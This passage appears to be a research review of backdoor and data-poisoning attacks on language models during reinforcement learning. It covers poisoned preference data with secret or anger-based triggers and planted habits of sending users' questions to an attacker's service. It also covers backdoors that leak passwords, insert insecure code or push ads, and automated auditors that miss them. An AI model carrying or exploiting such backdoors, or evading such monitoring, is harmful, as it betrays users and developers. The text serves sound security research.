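$$-\log \sigma\left(r(p, x_{\text{chosen}}) - r(p, x_{\text{rejected}})\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the reward model scores a safe response at 2 and a harmful one at 0. The loss is 0.13 if the annotator chose the safe response and 2.13 if the annotator chose the harmful one. Training on enough false choices therefore teaches the reward model to reverse its ranking when the secret word is present.

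The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safe response, and whether the backdoor then appeared in the finished chatbot.

| Comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger | Backdoor in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | – |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
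| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) was enough to corrupt the reward model, but the backdoor reached the chatbot only at 5% (about 2,100). The reward models at 4% and 5% were almost equally inaccurate when the trigger was present, so their accuracy doesn't explain why the backdoor reached the chatbot at 5% but not at 4%.

Rando and Tramèr trained the chatbots with PPO, which is part of why the attack is difficult. The reward model can reward a harmful response only after the chatbot has written one, and the attacker can't write it. TrojDRL's weak attacker likewise has to wait for the agent to try the target action. Poisoning more prompts gives the chatbot more chances to write a harmful response and be rewarded for it. A poisoning rate of 3% was enough when Rando and Tramèr ran PPO over the data twice, or when the attacker poisoned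 only requests about one topic, such as murder. In the second case, the backdoor worked mostly on that topic.

When the attack did work, reinforcement learning made it broader, and the trigger also caused harmful responses on subjects that weren't in the poisoned data. Models that received only supervised fine-tuning on the same data didn't generalise in this way.

The tests assume that nobody checks the annotators' work and that developers reuse the annotators' prompts in PPO. Without that reuse, the trigger might never appear during the chatbot's reinforcement learning.

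### Triggers that generalise to new wording

A fixed secret word is easy to filter out, and ordinary users are unlikely to type it. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses angry remarks as triggers. Its backdoor is meant to activate when a violent request comes with an expression of anger, even if the wording wasn't in the poisoned data.

Most of the experiments used DPO. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 86.1% of violent requests with familiar triggers and 85.6% with new ones. Choosing the same number of angry remarks at random, instead of picking representative ones, reduced success with new triggers to 63.4%. A fixed secret word scored 51.2% on this test, but that comparison means little because that backdoor was not trained to respond to anger.

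The attack also worked with PPO. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a model with 3 billion parameters gave harmful responses to 65.5% of requests with new triggers. When the trigger was a fixed secret word instead, the figure was 62.3%. These results are hard to reconcile with the 5% poisoning rate that Rando and Tramèr needed. Some of the gap may come from the models, which weren't very safe to begin with, since about 22% to 24% of their responses to other inputs were also harmful. Dutta and colleagues also poisoned only violent requests, and Rando and Tramèr had found that a narrow topic lowers the required rate.

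Six existing defenses did little against GREAT in a test on a smaller model. The best, which merges the suspect model with others, cut the attack's success rate with new triggers from 75.8% to 53.2%. The other five left it above 70%.

Training that uses a program to check answers doesn't need a reward model, so a dishonest annotator has none to corrupt. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoors in RLVR* that an attacker can still implant a backdoor by poisoning less than 2% of the training prompts, without changing the program.

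### When clean training strengthens a planted habit

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, November 2026) showed that an attacker may not need to tamper with the reinforcement learning data. During fine-tuning, poisoned examples taught Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to send the user's question to an outside service and use the reply in their answers. The attacker runs this service and can therefore record the questions and choose the replies.

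After fine-tuning, the habit appeared in only 0% to 0.2% of responses. The models then went through reinforcement learning on clean questions with an honest reward. By the end, they consulted the service in 40% to 98% of their responses to training questions.

The explanation lies in how the training algorithm compares responses. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the model answer each question several times and judges every response against the rest of its group. In Guo and colleagues' notation, response $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

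$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model answers a hard question four times. Three responses use only the model's own reasoning, are wrong, and receive a reward of 0. The fourth consults the service, which returns the correct answer, and receives a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the fourth response has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training therefore strongly reinforces consulting the service. If all four responses had been correct, every reward would have equalled the mean and training would not have reinforced the habit. The habit therefore spreads through questions that the model can't reliably answer alone.

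A simplified model also explains why the habit can stay hidden and then spread suddenly. Let $p$ be the share of responses that consult the service and $d$ the extra reward they earn on average. For a policy with just these two options, the basic policy gradient pushes the habit with a strength proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,d.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001 at $p = 0.1\%$ and 0.25 at $p = 50\%$, about 250 times as large. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes these numbers, but the algorithm still has few examples of a rare behaviour to reinforce.

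The training runs followed this pattern. Qwen3-8B's measured rate stayed at zero for the first 144 steps and was close to 100% by step 300. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to change around step 40, and its rate reached about 98% in the main run. In three more runs with different random seeds, it reached 40% to 65%.

Lai and colleagues cite timing as evidence for the mechanism, because responses that used the service began to receive a higher advantage around step 80, before they became common. But the reported rate of use is exactly zero until step 144. It must be missing some early calls, since a response has to occur before it can receive an advantage. Another Qwen3-8B run gives clearer evidence that the model mostly learned to get the answers from the service. Its accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% as the share of responses using the service rose from 2% to 97%.

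### How far the habit spreads

The models consulted the service much less often on questions unlike those in training. In Lai and colleagues' tests on two sets of general-knowledge questions, the rate was 13% to 30%. Training on a wider range of questions narrowed the gap, so a developer who makes the training data more varied could also cause the models to consult the service on more kinds of questions.

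The basic version has no trigger, so the behavior it plants is not strictly a backdoor. A second version trained the models to use the service only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. On new questions, Qwen3-8B used the service about 30% of the time with the phrase and never without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 used it about 73% of the time with the phrase, but also about 7% of the time without it, which a developer might notice. The version with a trigger needed far fewer poisoned examples than the basic version.

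Amplification also requires the model to produce the backdoor response at least occasionally beforehand. When Lai and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with a smaller share of poisoned data, 600 steps of the same reinforcement learning failed to bring out the response. This makes sense, because the algorithm can't reward a response that the model never produces. The threshold is unclear because they give the smaller share as 2% of the fine-tuning data, but state elsewhere that poisoned examples made up less than 1% of the data in their experiments.

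The test conditions favoured the attacker in other ways too. The service had a table with the correct answer to every training and test question. A real attacker would have this only if the developer trained on public data, and would otherwise need a model better than the victim. The attack also requires a training environment that allows internet connections. Blocking them removes the extra reward that reinforces the habit.

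### Replies that change the model itself

The service can also slip other content into its replies. In one experiment, it added a recommendation for one 3D printer brand to each correct answer and asked the model to copy the recommendation. Qwen3-8B copied it, so the reward for the correct answer also reinforced the recommendation. On 103 new questions about 3D printers, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%.

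Lai and colleagues then replaced the recommendation with insecure code. On new programming tasks, the share of insecure code from Qwen3-8B rose from 6% to 72%, counting only responses that didn't consult the service. The share stayed at 2% in a model without the poisoned examples. In a third model, Nemotron-3-Nano, it rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points, but that model had also received fewer poisoned examples.

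Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the brand recommendation, describing it as an attempt to make the model advertise a product. This refusal protected it only against that variant. It kept sending questions to the service, because a request for help with a question contains nothing that its safety training had taught it to reject. It might also fail to refuse less obvious content.

Automated auditors were of little use. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 responses from the training of Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of the 13 had used the service. Lai and colleagues also asked Claude Haiku to review responses, and refined its instructions several times. With the best version of the instructions, it raised 22 alarms, of which one was correct.

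They suggest that a reviewer who looks specifically for unusual tool use would probably do better. That may be true of a human reviewer, but the automated auditor's final instructions already included looking for requests to outside services. A simple log of network connections might work better than either, since every request to the service has to leave the training environment.

### Does reinforcement learning remove backdoors or strengthen them?

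Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%. After clean harmlessness training with either PPO or DPO, the rate was close to zero in every model they tested.

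Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning neither removed nor clearly strengthened a backdoor in programming agents built on a supplier's model. The backdoor makes the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker when it sees a certain comment in the code. It worked 100% of the time before further training. Clean supervised fine-tuning cut this to 8%, 20% and 7% in three models of different sizes, and reinforcement learning on programming tasks then left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. In another test, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but each figure comes from only 100 inputs, so the increase could be chance.

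These results are compatible once we ask what the reward does to the planted behaviour.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Effect of the later reward on it | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | Penalises it | Over 90% to near zero |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | Sending out a password file | None, since clean tasks lack the trigger | 20% to 20% |
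| Hu and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter model | Running the attacker's program | Probably none, for the same reason | 91.3% to 92.7%, over 32 tries |
| Lai and colleagues | Consulting an outside service | Rewards it | 0–0.2% to 40–98% |

The expression $p(1-p)\,d$ covers all of these cases. The behaviour spreads if it earns extra reward, which makes $d$ positive, and fades if it reduces reward, which makes $d$ negative. If the trigger never appears in training, $p$ is practically zero, and the backdoor can change only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

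The table alone can't prove this explanation, because the experiments also differ in their models, their planted behaviours and the stage at which the attacker intervened. Sanderson and colleagues ran a better test, changing the reward while keeping the planted backdoor the same. PPO removed the backdoor when the human feedback was honest, but the backdoor remained active when 5% of the comparisons were falsified. The same false feedback had little effect on models that had not been poisoned earlier.

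They conclude that clean training deactivates a backdoor without erasing it. These two runs alone don't establish this, because the false feedback was present from the start of PPO, so the backdoor never had to recover from clean training. The backdoor may simply have produced harmful responses for the corrupted reward model to reward. That would help explain why Rando and Tramèr's attack on the feedback alone required so many poisoned comparisons.

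Safety training doesn't always penalise the relevant behaviour. Zhan and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which a backdoor that made a model insert vulnerabilities into code stayed active through PPO training for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. A reward that favours secure code can't discourage a model from inserting vulnerabilities if it never inserts them during training.

A behaviour can also grow without earning reward itself. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, brand recommendations and insecure code earned no reward, but they spread because the model copied them together with correct answers. This conflicts with the researchers' claim that reinforcement learning wouldn't amplify behaviours unrelated to the reward. A developer therefore has to consider what tends to accompany a rewarded response, as well as what the reward is meant to encourage.
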